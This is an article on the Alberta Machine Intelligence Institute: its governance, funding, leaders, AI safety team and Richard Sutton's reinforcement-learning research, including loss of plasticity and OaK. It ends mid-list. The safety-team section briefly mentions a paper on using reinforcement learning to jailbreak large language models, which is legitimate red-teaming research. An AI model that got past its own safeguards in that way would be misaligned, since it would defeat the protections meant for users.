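# The leadership of Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute

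## What Amii is and how it is governed

The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, or Amii, is a non-profit organisation in Edmonton, Alberta. It funds artificial intelligence research, teaches people how the technology works, and helps companies and public bodies adopt it. Canada has two other national AI institutes, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii grew out of a research centre at the University of Alberta, and most of its scientists are still professors there.

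Amii is best known for reinforcement learning, and the University of Alberta, in *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute*, counts it among the world's largest centres for that field. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries different actions, gets a reward signal when things go well, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

A board of directors oversees Amii, and its chief executive, Cam Linke, runs it. Richard Sutton, its Chief Scientific Advisor, and Adam White, its Director of Scientific Operations, are also university professors. About 70 researchers have the title of Amii Fellow, a federal research chair held through Amii, or both. The federal and provincial governments also have influence because they provide large sums and say what they want in return.

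### From university centre to non-profit

In 2000 Alberta's government put $500 million into an endowment for science, the Alberta Ingenuity Fund. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) The fund then held a competition for new research centres. Research Money reported in *Alberta begins long process of building province's future research strengths* that twenty-six groups sent letters of intent, ten submitted full proposals and two won. One winner worked on carbohydrates and the other on machine learning. The machine learning centre was to get $1.2 million in its first year and about $7 million over five years.

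Russ Greiner, a computer scientist at the university, led the new centre. Greiner (2002) announced it in *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning* on 16 October 2002 and invited applications from people ranging from master's students to senior professors. The first topics were bioinformatics and computer games, and did not include reinforcement learning.

The "I" in the centre's initials, AICML, first stood for "Ingenuity" and later for "Innovates". The change probably came in 2010 or soon after. Early in 2010 the province merged Alberta Ingenuity into a new agency, Alberta Innovates – Technology Futures, as Research Money reported in *Alberta Innovates*. Amii's *Origin Story* says the centre "soon" took its second name after it came under Alberta Innovates. *Our Story*, a newer Amii account, dates the change to 2016, which is too late. The name Alberta Innovates Centre for Machine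 Learning already appears in Hicks's newspaper column *How do we keep Big Brains in Alberta?* (September 2015) and in the acknowledgements of the thesis *Message Passing and Combinatorial Optimization* (2015).

The institute switched to its present name in 2016. Murray (2016) introduced the name "Amii" in *AICML and Amii Collaboration* on 16 November, while the institute was still part of the university.

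The institute became independent in 2017. AICML had been a small operation with a core budget of about $2 million a year, by Hicks's account, most of it from the provincial agency. It already had a board of some kind, since the investment firm Kensington announced in *Tom Kennedy Joins Board of Alberta Innovates Center for Machine Learning* that one of its people had joined. Alberta Innovates then spent nearly $2 million to help turn the university institute into a separate non-profit, still affiliated with the university.

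Federal money arrived the same year. Ottawa announced the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in its March 2017 budget and renewed it four years later, according to Hemmadi's *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* (2026). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a multidisciplinary research organisation, leads the strategy and coordinates the three institutes. The strategy aims to "establish and sustain Canada's global leadership in AI research and talent", according to the University of Alberta's *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026).

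For the institutes, this means recruiting strong researchers and keeping them in Canada, training students, and helping industry use AI responsibly. Amii also works with CIFAR, Mila, Vector and the National Research Council in the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body for AI safety research. Alberta Innovates' *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute* describes Amii's provincial mandate as building expertise in machine learning and putting it to commercial use across Alberta's economy. Amii therefore answers to a federal government that mainly wants research talent and a provincial government that mainly wants local results, though these aims overlap a good deal.

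### The board, the chief executive and the scientific posts

In *Our Story*, Amii describes its board as a group of leaders from academia, industry and the public sector who provide "strategic oversight" and keep the institute to its mission. Amii does not say there who appoints the directors, how long they serve or which decisions need their vote. A non-profit's board normally hires the chief executive and approves the budget. Amii's board presumably does both, but no public document confirms it.

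Joan Hertz, a lawyer and governance consultant, chairs the board. She joined with four others in 2021, when Bruce Johnson was chair (*New directors bring expertise in government, business, startups and venture capital*, 2021). In January 2026 Amii listed ten directors. Three work at the University of Alberta: Matina Kalcounis-Rueppell, the dean of science; Elan MacDonald, the vice-president for external relations; and Patrick Pilarski, a professor and Amii Fellow. Several others come from investment firms, including Todd Simpson of Inovia Capital and Gerri Sinclair of Kensington Capital. Another director, John Knubley, was the senior civil servant in the federal innovation department from 2012 to 2019 and says he helped found and fund Amii.

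On 24 March 2026 Amii added two more: Peter Tertzakian, an energy analyst and author, and Veer Gidwaney, who has founded and sold three companies. If nobody has left since January, that makes twelve. Neither newcomer is an AI researcher. Hertz said she expected them to "push us to expand our reach and impact", and both spoke mainly about using AI in industry.

Some directors oversee Amii while also having a stake in its work. Kalcounis-Rueppell is a dean at the university to which Amii gave $30 million for new professors. Pilarski holds his own chair through the institute. Simpson's firm is a partner in a new venture fund for start-ups from the three institutes. None of this is evidence of anything improper, and such an institute would be hard to run without people who know the university and the start-up market. But these ties make the rules on conflicts of interest important, and Amii leaves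 them out of its public account of governance.

Linke runs the organisation, and the board oversees it. In March 2026 Amii listed an Office of the CEO, which covers relations with universities and governments as well as AI trust and safety, and separate units for advanced technology, industry, start-ups, training, communications, and finance and IT. Advanced Technology was the largest, with almost 40 people. Some of the paperwork for research still goes through the University of Alberta, nine years after Amii became independent. The finance and administration group included six people whom Amii marked as university staff, including an analyst for trust accounts and an assistant to the Fellows.

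Sutton's role is less clear. Amii lists him among its research Fellows and not in the Office of the CEO, and it has published no description of what the Chief Scientific Advisor does. *Upper Bound hails talent acquisition, looks to commercialization* (Gallant, 2026) calls him "chief scientific officer", which is not the title Amii uses. The difference matters a little because an officer, unlike an adviser, would normally have staff and a budget. Mila has a chief scientific officer, Hugo Larochelle. No public document gives Sutton authority over Amii's spending, hiring or public positions.

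Amii has also not made public whether White reports to Linke, to Sutton or to the board. One would guess from his title that he handles the day-to-day business of the research side, such as nominations and internal grants.

### Fellows and chairs

Amii gives some researchers the title of Amii Fellow. A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a researcher with a five-year award from the federal strategy. One of the three institutes nominates each candidate, and CIFAR announces the appointments.

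The University of Alberta's job advertisement *Tenure-Track Positions in Artificial Intelligence Applied to Science, Healthcare, or Society* (2024) describes the usual route to becoming an Amii Fellow. The university hires the researcher as a professor in an ordinary department, with the usual teaching, graduate students and grants. Amii then nominates the new professor for a chair, which comes with research funding for at least five years. The professor also becomes an Amii Fellow, with access to Amii's internal funds and administrative help. Because Amii is a sponsor rather than the employer, Linke cannot direct a tenured professor's research as he directs his own staff, although he has some influence over who gets money.

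The university and Amii do not say who pays which part of a salary. Hemmadi describes the chairs as helping institutes and universities pay for "faculty and their labs", which suggests that the funding covers both salaries and lab costs. In May 2026 CIFAR committed $24 million to 42 chairs across nine universities, an average of about $570,000 per chair over five years, or a little under $115,000 a year. That money also has to cover students and equipment.

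People do not always receive the two titles at the same time. Amii (2025) welcomed Terence Blaskovits, a chemist, and six other University of Alberta professors as Fellows in August 2025, and Amii (2025) announced his chair in December. Fellows do not have to be full-time professors, and the University of Alberta's *Amii Fellows* includes an adjunct and an emeritus. Amii has not made public how it chooses its Fellows.

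Chairs at other universities often lack the title of Fellow, probably because it goes with a post in Edmonton. When Amii announced chairs for Elina Robeva of the University of British Columbia and Geoffrey Rockwell of the University of Alberta, it called Rockwell a Fellow and Robeva an assistant professor. The University of Alberta describes the title as "a unique distinction at the University of Alberta", while the chairs can go to researchers elsewhere in western Canada. The link to Edmonton is an inference from practice, since Amii has published no rule.

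A count of Amii's team page from March 2026 gives 61 researchers:

| Title | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Fellow and Canada CIFAR AI Chair | 32 |
| Fellow only | 18 |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chair only | 11 |

The total had been 57 in August 2025. By July 2026 it was 71, according to the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026), which doesn't break the figure down by title. The split has shifted since March, because at least two of the 18 who were only Fellows, the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost and the biologist Russell Dinnage, received chairs in May.

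Much of this growth comes from one recruitment campaign. In 2023 Amii promised the University of Alberta $30 million over five years to recruit 20 AI researchers. Academica's *UAlberta receives $30M investment from Amii* reported that the money came from the federal strategy through CIFAR, and that the recruits would become Amii Fellows and be eligible for chairs. On 21 May 2026 the two institutions declared the campaign complete with 25 hires, five more than planned, which works out to $1.2 million per hire. Only some of the 25 have chairs so far.

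The campaign deliberately extended beyond computer science. Linke told Hemmadi that he wanted people "who have a foot in two different domains", and the recruits work on subjects such as health, energy, agriculture and space. Although Amii employs none of the professors, it exercises power at the university by using its money to change which departments do AI research.

### Who pays, and what they want

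CIFAR had $162.2 million in federal money for the chairs programme, and the May 2026 round used up the last of it. Three-quarters of the positions in that round went to people with ties to Amii, including renewals for Sutton and Pilarski. In July 2025, CIFAR and the three institutes had asked Ottawa for another $186 million to keep the programme going until 2036. They argued that Canada would otherwise have no way to recruit more AI talent amid global competition.

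In June 2026, a new national strategy, AI for All, committed over $200 million to the three institutes and CAISI, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The commitments include about 70 more chairs, $50 million for CAISI and $130 million for turning research into businesses, partly by supporting founders who build companies on research ideas. The institutes are also involved in a venture fund, run with Inovia Capital, that aims to raise US$100 million for at least 55 start-ups.

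The federal government has not published a separate figure for Amii's share. Amii's success in May is a poor guide to how it will do in the next round, because the recruitment campaign had just brought many new candidates to Edmonton.

Two smaller federal commitments concern Amii specifically. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records $19.7 million to Amii from April 2025 to March 2029, in exchange for a computing cluster that researchers and industry can use. In September 2026 the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced $13 million for a national AI literacy programme led by Amii. *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative* (Cole, 2026) reports that the programme should reach about a million post-secondary students, with courses for the wider public by the end of the year. Partner organisations will deliver part of the programme, so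 it is unclear how much of the $13 million will go to Amii. Success will also be hard to judge. When asked in *Q&A* (Cole, 2026) what would make an average Canadian "AI literate", Linke said he was not sure he had a specific metric and that the aim was to give people agency.

Alberta's commitment is larger than either. In July 2026 the province promised Amii $50 million over five years, compared with about $100 million in total since 2002. Five ministries are paying: Technology and Innovation and Advanced Education give $15 million each, Assisted Living and Social Services gives $10 million, and the primary health care ministry and the schools and childcare ministry give $5 million each. In 2025 Amii described its provincial support as coming through Alberta Innovates, but it has since dropped that wording.

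The province wants better public services and health care, a workforce ready for AI, and more Alberta companies using it. It also wants intellectual property developed with its money to stay in Alberta, and will use a new provincial office to keep it there. The terms are otherwise loose. *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years* (Cole, 2026) noted that the government had not explained what the applications would look like. But $20 million of the $50 million comes from ministries that deal with health, social services and schools, which will presumably expect tools they can use.

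Amii also earns money from companies through partnerships, sponsorships and fees for services. In return, companies get help with their AI projects and access to the university's graduates. Amii gives no current total for this income. In an undated fact sheet from when it had only 11 chairs, Amii counted 49 formal industry partnerships and $21 million from industry for academic research.

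## The people who have run Amii

Cam Linke has been Amii's chief executive since November 2019. He still held the post on 11 September 2026, when Cole published an interview with him, and there has been no sign of a successor since. Only one other person has held the title. Before 2018, a professor served as scientific director, and from about 2010 the centre also had an executive director.

| Head | Post | Dates |
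|---|---|---|
| Russ Greiner | Scientific director | 2002 to about 2009 |
| Osmar Zaïane | Scientific director | 2009 to 2020 |
| Cameron Schuler | Executive director | About 2010 to 2018 |
| Cam Linke | Interim executive director | May to October 2018 |
| John Shillington | Chief executive | October 2018 to November 2019 |
| Cam Linke | Chief executive | Since November 2019 |

### The university years

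Four AI researchers persuaded the Alberta government to fund a machine learning centre. One of them, Greiner, became its first scientific director, according to Amii's *Russ Greiner Awarded CS-Can/InfoCan Honor* (2023). Amii also counts Randy Goebel and Robert Holte among the founders, and the fourth was probably Jonathan Schaeffer. Neither Goebel nor Holte seems to have directed the centre, but Goebel sat on Amii's board for a time, and the University of Alberta lists him as a former chair of Amii's Fellows Membership Committee. He was also once chief scientist of Alberta Innovates.

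Much of Greiner's job was recruitment. He recalls that the founders decided to ask "superstars" such as Richard Sutton, Dale Schuurmans and Michael Bowling to come to Edmonton, and that "we were lucky they all said Yes". When the centre won an Alberta technology award in 2006, ASTech's *2006 Winner* reported that the centre had 24 principal and affiliate investigators, 8 research associates and postdoctoral fellows, 13 software developers and 49 graduate students. Its research had already led to some commercial success, including a poker program that earned substantial revenue for an Edmonton spin-off company, but advising companies was not yet a separate business.

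A University of Alberta profile that mentions honours Greiner received in 2007 calls him the current director, so he was still in charge that year or later. Zaïane, who works on finding patterns in large databases, held the post from 2009 to 2020, according to CIFAR. Amii's *Osmar Zaïane honoured with CAIAC Lifetime Achievement Award* (2025) places his term in the period when the institute belonged to the university, but by CIFAR's dates he stayed for about three years after it left. Amii's staff list of March 2026 has no scientific director, and it isn't clear whether Adam White's post, Director of Scientific Operations, replaced that position.

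Schuler was executive director for most of Zaïane's term. He held the job for eight years, according to the Vector Institute, where he is now chief commercialization officer. Vector gives no dates, but Linke took over as interim head in May 2018, so Schuler probably started around 2010. He had an MBA and had held senior posts, including chief executive and chief financial officer, in technology, life sciences and energy companies. The centre therefore had an experienced manager alongside its scientist well before it became independent. It had also grown to about 125 people, by Kensington's count. If the dates are right, Schuler was in charge when it became a non-profit in 2017.

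### The first chief executive

Linke, then a board member, filled in for five months in 2018. The board then hired John Shillington, who started on 1 October. He had spent eight years at Cybera, a non-profit that works on Alberta's computing networks, most recently as vice-president of technology.

Amii's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute appoints John Shillington as CEO* (2018) lists four tasks for him: supporting research and training at the university, helping Alberta companies build AI skills, attracting corporate research labs, and teaching the province's workforce about AI. Only the first had been the centre's main business under Greiner.

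In an interview published by Cybera (2019), Shillington said Amii was getting five to ten inquiries a day from academics, entrepreneurs and organisations. One programme paired Amii's scientists with organisations that had a particular problem to solve. Amii was too small to help everyone, so another programme aimed to map the other AI groups in Alberta and send people to them.

One client, an energy brokerage, wanted to know if machine learning could predict market swings. Amii's scientists found no strong correlation in the firm's data and concluded that this was impossible, at least for now. They then learned that the firm was struggling to get information from its chatbots into its forms, and began working on that instead. Shillington said Amii wanted companies to learn to use the technology themselves and did not want to build commercial products.

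Shillington left after about thirteen months. Linke took over in November 2019, but Amii did not announce the appointment until 15 April 2020, and it gave no reason for the change.

### Cam Linke

Linke came from Edmonton's startup scene. He co-founded Startup Edmonton, founded the investment fund Flightpath Ventures and started the local DemoCamp, according to Amii's *Media Release* (2020). He had also been chief executive of Touch Metric and a product manager at the website Nexopia. BetaKit's *Cam Linke joins Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute as CEO* adds that he had been on the board since 2015, two years before the institute left the university.

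He was also a researcher, and when he became chief executive he was still studying under Sutton and White. He worked on how a learning machine should choose its actions when the aim is to learn more. A machine with many things to predict has to divide its time among them, and one approach is to give it an "intrinsic reward", a reward for learning itself. In 2020 Amii listed four of his papers, all co-written with White. By 2022 Amii was writing about his studies in the past tense, without mentioning a degree.

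Linke is in an unusual position for a chief executive because one of his supervisors was already Amii's Chief Scientific Advisor, and the other now directs its scientific operations. He presumably understands the research better than most managers would, and Sutton publicly welcomed his appointment. But Linke may find it hard to overrule the people who taught him.

Linke also advises the governments that fund Amii. In April 2022 he joined the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, as Amii's *Cam Linke Joins National AI Advisory Council* (2022) reported. He was also on two Alberta working groups at the time, one on research capital and one on commercialisation. Before he joined the council, one of its working groups had recommended expanding the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which provides much of Amii's money. Yoshua Bengio of Mila and Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR,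 were also on the council and had a similar interest in the strategy.

His best-known policy advice is to buy from Canadian companies. "Be a customer of Canadian startups," he said in a podcast recorded in May 2025, adding that every company needs customers and that none had died from having too many. BetaKit's *Amii CEO Cam Linke says Canada's AI strategy requires customers* presented this as advice on national strategy, which would make governments one of the main buyers he had in mind, though the quoted words apply equally to large companies. Ottawa's 2026 strategy matches his advice only in part, because its commercialisation money mostly helps people build companies and does not guarantee that anyone will buy what those companies make.

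### The goal for 2025

In a letter to the Amii community in 2020, Linke said he wanted to make Amii the world's leading AI and machine learning research institute by 2025. The board's chair had expressed a similar ambition when Shillington was hired, speaking of making Alberta the world's leading destination for AI.

*Osmar Zaïane*, a profile by Canada's AI research association, CAIAC, calls Amii "one of the world's top machine learning institutes", and the Vector Institute uses similar words in its profile of Schuler. Both profiles praise a former head of Amii. Neither cites a ranking, and no published ranking shows that Amii has reached that level.

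The figures Amii publishes, such as its numbers of researchers and new professors, mostly measure size. They show growth, but not how good or influential the research was. Shortly before the deadline, Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, but he had begun the winning work decades before Linke took charge, so the award is weak evidence about Linke's record.

Rankings based on research papers would not settle the question either, because they usually compare universities. They would leave out Amii's chairs at the University of British Columbia and might include Alberta professors who have nothing to do with Amii. If "leading" means leading in all of AI, Linke almost certainly missed the goal, because by 2025 a few companies with far more money and computing power were building the most capable systems. It is easier to argue that Amii leads in reinforcement learning alone,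 but that is a much narrower goal than the one he set.

### Upper Bound and the literacy initiative

Amii's public role has grown under Linke. Its annual conference in Edmonton, Upper Bound, drew a record 6,000 people in 2025, according to BetaKit, and reached its fifth edition in May 2026. Amii makes major announcements there, including a partnership with Google on AI literacy in 2025 and the end of its recruitment campaign in 2026. Its scientists also speak at the conference, and Sutton closed the 2025 event with a talk on AI as the next step in human evolution.

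Training has become a large part of Amii's work. In March 2026 Amii listed 19 people in its training unit, compared with 17 in the industry and start-up units combined. Amii still helps companies too, partly with federal money. *Grants and Contributions* records a federal contribution of $3.1 million to help small and medium-sized Alberta firms adopt AI between 2024 and 2027.

The National AI Literacy Initiative, the $13 million federal programme, is Amii's biggest training project so far. Amii set its launch for 21 September 2026. It has separate courses for post-secondary students, schoolteachers and the general public, all free and to be available in English and French. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches free AI training program targeting 1 million Canadians* reports that it should reach more than 50,000 teachers as well as the million students. The budget comes to about $12 for each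 of them, before counting the general public, so most of the teaching will probably have to be online.

Much of the material is based on courses that Amii has offered for the past decade. Linke told Cole that the student courses focus on preparing for work, while those for the general public are more "civic" and aim to help people understand the technology. He wants people to have the agency to deal with AI at work and in their own lives, and says Amii is not "charging in telling everybody what they need to do". BetaKit reported in *Minister says Canada's national AI literacy training will go live next month* (2026) that the public course takes 90 minutes and was due to open in December 2026. That is enough time to explain roughly how a chatbot works and when not to trust it, but probably not much more.

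The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objected that the initiative puts adoption before safety. Amii says it wants Canadians to use AI safely, but the federation has a point about the motives. Cole describes the initiative as part of the government's plan to build trust and increase "AI buy-in". Amii has argued for more AI training on the grounds that a skills shortage is holding back adoption and costing $16 billion a year in lost economic gains. A programme with those aims can still teach people about the risks, but its sponsors have an interest in people using AI more.

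The results will be hard to separate from Amii's other training. In June 2025 Google set up a $13 million fund for AI training in Canada, and Decoder (2025) reported that Amii was one of four recipients and would lead a group providing AI education to students. That money is separate from the federal $13 million, although both projects are partly for students. Around the same time, Amii said its literacy work had reached more than 250,000 people, and in 2026 it said 1.2 million. Neither figure shows how many people finished a course or what they learned.

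### The safety team

Amii's AI safety team is much newer and smaller. Ottawa created CAISI, the federal AI safety institute, in November 2024, and two months later Amii hired Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac as its first Director of AI Trust and Safety. She was previously head of global partnerships and growth at the Responsible AI Institute, and her background is mainly in business development and policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac* lists her as a policy adviser to the institute.

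Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department, leads CAISI. According to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, CAISI relies on the National Research Council and, through CIFAR, on researchers elsewhere in Canada. Amii's team is among the researchers who work through CIFAR. Leadership Canada describes the team's job as research for CAISI on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable current systems. Škopac and the Amii Fellow Geoffrey Rockwell also sit on the council of CAISI's research programme at CIFAR.

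The team had five members in January 2026: Škopac, two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. All five were in the Office of the CEO, so Škopac probably reports to Linke. They decided to start with reinforcement learning, Amii's strongest area, which AI companies now use widely to train their models. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes a plan to study weaknesses in frontier models and find ways to design and test new safeguards. Škopac spent 2025 mostly on hiring and planning, and expected the research to get going in 2026.

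Škopac rejects the idea that safety and innovation are in conflict. "Both matter, and that's the work we're doing here," she said in Amii's *The Foundation of Trust* (2025). Her view suits an institute that is paid to help companies adopt AI. It is less helpful when a system is useful but no one can show that it is safe, because a company or government then has to choose.

Amii's *AI Trust & Safety* lists three papers by the team. *Learning to be Cautious*, dated October 2025, has five authors, but only Montaser Mohammedalamen was on the safety staff in March 2026. The other two papers are from July 2026. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* has nine authors, including four members of the team and Patrick Pilarski, who is on Amii's board. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* is about using reinforcement learning to bypass the safeguards of large language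 models, and all of its authors are members of the team. Three papers is a reasonable output for five people in their first full year of research, though it is too early to say whether CAISI or the AI companies will use the work.

Other Amii researchers work on safety with money from CAISI's research programme. In October 2025 Amii named Matthew Taylor, Mi Jung Park and Randy Goebel as recipients of the first grants. Three months later Škopac listed the project leaders as Taylor, Park and James Benoit, the postdoctoral fellow on her team.

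## Richard Sutton's role and the focus on reinforcement learning

Richard Sutton is the main reason people associate Amii with reinforcement learning. He came to Edmonton in 2003, the year after the provincial machine learning centre opened, and founded the university's Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalls that by then he had been dying of cancer for some years, had gone into another remission, and decided he "might as well just try to get another job".

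Sutton studied psychology at Stanford in the 1970s but found the discipline resistant to new ideas, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). He then took a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and formed a long partnership with Andrew Barto.

Sutton has often worked for companies while at the university. In 2017 he founded DeepMind's Alberta office with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, both now Amii Fellows. The office had closed by June 2023, when Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he planned to continue its work through a non-profit, OpenMind Research. That year he also joined Keen Technologies, an AI start-up founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack.

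Much of Sutton's visible work as Chief Scientific Advisor is teaching and speaking. He started the Tea Time Talks, a summer series in which students and researchers try out early ideas, and he usually sits in the audience and asks questions. His former students include David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Doina Precup, who was running DeepMind's Montreal office in 2025. Adam White and Linke were also his students, so Sutton probably has more influence at Amii than his title suggests.

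### The Turing Award and temporal-difference learning

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Sutton and Barto the 2024 Turing Award for laying the foundations of reinforcement learning. They developed algorithms that combined learning by trial and error, already an old idea in psychology, with optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards the best result. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998), made reinforcement learning a field of its own.

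Sutton's best-known algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which deals with rewards that come late. A chess player finds out only at the end whether the game is won, and by then it is hard to tell which moves helped. A machine using this method keeps an estimate of how well things are likely to turn out from each situation. After every step it compares the old estimate with what it has just learned, and corrects it a little:

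V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the situation the machine was in, and s′ is the one it reaches next.
- V(s) and V(s′) are its estimates of the total future reward from each situation.
- r is the reward it receives on the way from s to s′.
- γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less.
- α (alpha), the step size, sets how far each correction goes.
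- The arrow means "replace the value on the left with the result on the right".

Suppose the machine has V(s) = 0.5 and moves to a situation with V(s′) = 0.8. It receives no reward, so r = 0, and it uses γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Based on this move, the new estimate of V(s) is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which differs from the old one by 0.22. The machine corrects a tenth of that error, raising V(s) to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. If it makes the same move again and V(s′) has not changed, the error shrinks to 0.198 and V(s) rises to about 0.542. With enough repetitions, V(s) approaches 0.72.

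The machine has learned something here without any reward, because one estimate improved another. Over many games, the effect of a win spreads backwards from the last positions to earlier ones. The error can also improve the machine's behaviour. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave the example of chess, where capturing a piece raises the player's expectation of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move.

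When a machine learns from estimates, a bad estimate can corrupt others. In some settings, especially when the machine learns about one way of behaving while following another, the errors can grow instead of shrinking. Sutton and his colleagues later developed variants of temporal-difference learning, including gradient and emphatic algorithms, to keep the learning stable.

### The Alberta Plan and the other Fellows

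By 2022 Sutton wanted to turn these separate algorithms into a complete learning machine. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) set out a five-to-ten-year research programme aimed at understanding intelligence rather than at immediate applications. The three researchers described it as the work of their own groups in Alberta and of like-minded people elsewhere, so other Amii Fellows don't have to follow it.

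*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* has twelve steps. The first two concern how a machine can keep learning from a stream of data and find useful features in it. The next four cover prediction and control, including problems that never end and so have no final score. In step seven, the machine learns to plan with a model of the world. Steps eight, ten and eleven are prototypes of whole AI systems, and step nine covers planning and exploration. The last step is "intelligence amplification", in which a machine increases a person's abilities. Researchers do not have to follow the order strictly, and some had already worked on the later steps.

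Several other Fellows work on reinforcement learning in their own ways:

- Michael Bowling studies games with hidden information, such as poker, where a player must act without seeing the opponent's cards.
- Csaba Szepesvári works on the mathematical theory, including how much experience an algorithm needs before it can act well.
- Martha White develops algorithms that learn predictions reliably from a continuing stream of experience.
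- Marlos Machado studies how machines explore and how they can learn skills that last for many steps.

Roughly ten of Amii's 50 Fellows in March 2026, or about 20 percent, worked mainly on reinforcement learning. The exact share depends on how one counts people who use reinforcement learning as a tool in another field, but Amii's recruitment campaign has probably lowered it.

### Loss of plasticity

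The first step of the Alberta Plan, continual learning, has turned out to be hard. Developers normally train a neural network, then freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) before people use it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton and the Amii chair Rupam Mahmood, tested what happens if training continues. They found that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things. They called this loss of plasticity, which is a separate problem from forgetting old things.

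Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network to tell apart two of 1,000 classes at a time, for example cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so any lasting fall in accuracy would mean that the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached up to 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it performed about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is a much simpler system.

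The second test added new classes of images five at a time until there were 100. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5 percent less accurate by the end. Forgetting could not explain the result, because the team kept the old images in the training data.

The third test used reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot had to walk forwards, and the researchers changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. With the standard version of PPO, an algorithm that AI companies have also used to train language models, the robot walked worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance collapsed after improving for about three million steps. Many of the networks' artificial neurons had become almost inactive, and others had become too similar to each other.

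The team's proposed solution, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. The algorithm measures usefulness as a running average of the size of a unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing connections. It gives a chosen unit new random incoming connections and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the reset does not disturb the rest of the network. It then protects the unit for a while, since a new unit would otherwise look useless and be reset again immediately. In the 100-class test, replacing about one unit in the last 512-unit layer every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss.

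The evidence for the problem is strong, but the case for continual backpropagation as the solution is weaker. Dohare and colleagues concluded that a network stays plastic indefinitely only if new randomness is continually added. Yet in their ImageNet test, L2 regularization, an older method that pushes weights towards zero and adds no randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. On the robot, continual backpropagation also needed a little L2 regularization, because without it the results depended too much on the settings.

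It was also unclear whether large language models have the same problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) examines this in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the part that stores the vocabulary. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in a repeating cycle, using 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of one language before moving to the next. After every cycle they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

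All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The smallest declined after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. From these results, the researchers estimated when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with one billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. For 100 billion parameters the formula gives about 81 trillion, but that figure is little more than a guess, because such a model is over 300 times larger than any they tested. The measured effects were also small, often a percent or two.

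Researchers disagree about how much the test conditions matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that benchmarks may exaggerate loss of plasticity by switching tasks abruptly. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that it also occurred when they mixed all eight languages from the start, though in one of their models the decline came later with the mixture. Abrupt changes probably make the problem worse without being its only cause. Hernandez-Garcia's team did not test continual backpropagation, so it remains unproven for language models.

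Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old knowledge, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments do not show this, because they were designed to study the loss of the ability to learn new things and to exclude the effects of forgetting.

### The big world hypothesis and OaK

Sutton thinks continual learning is essential because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any machine in it, so a machine can never store a complete and accurate picture of the world. The machine has to rely on approximations and keep updating them for the part of the world it is in. Sutton's example is a new employee, who becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, since no training course could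 have covered them all.

People disagree about how a machine should cope with the size of the world, though few would deny that the world is big. In the interview, Patel pointed out that a language model can already use new information placed in the text it is reading, without any change to its weights. Sutton replied that a continual learner would put the information into the weights. That would help over years of work, when there is too much to reread each time. But the big world hypothesis does not show that earlier training on human text is useless, since a new employee also benefits from having gone to school.

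Sutton's design for a machine that can learn in a big world is OaK, short for "Options and Knowledge", the eleventh step of the Alberta Plan. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. Knowledge is what the machine learns about the results of following its options. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives five steps by which the machine builds up more abstract ideas. A household robot might go through them like this:

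1. It constructs a feature from what it senses, such as "the door is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
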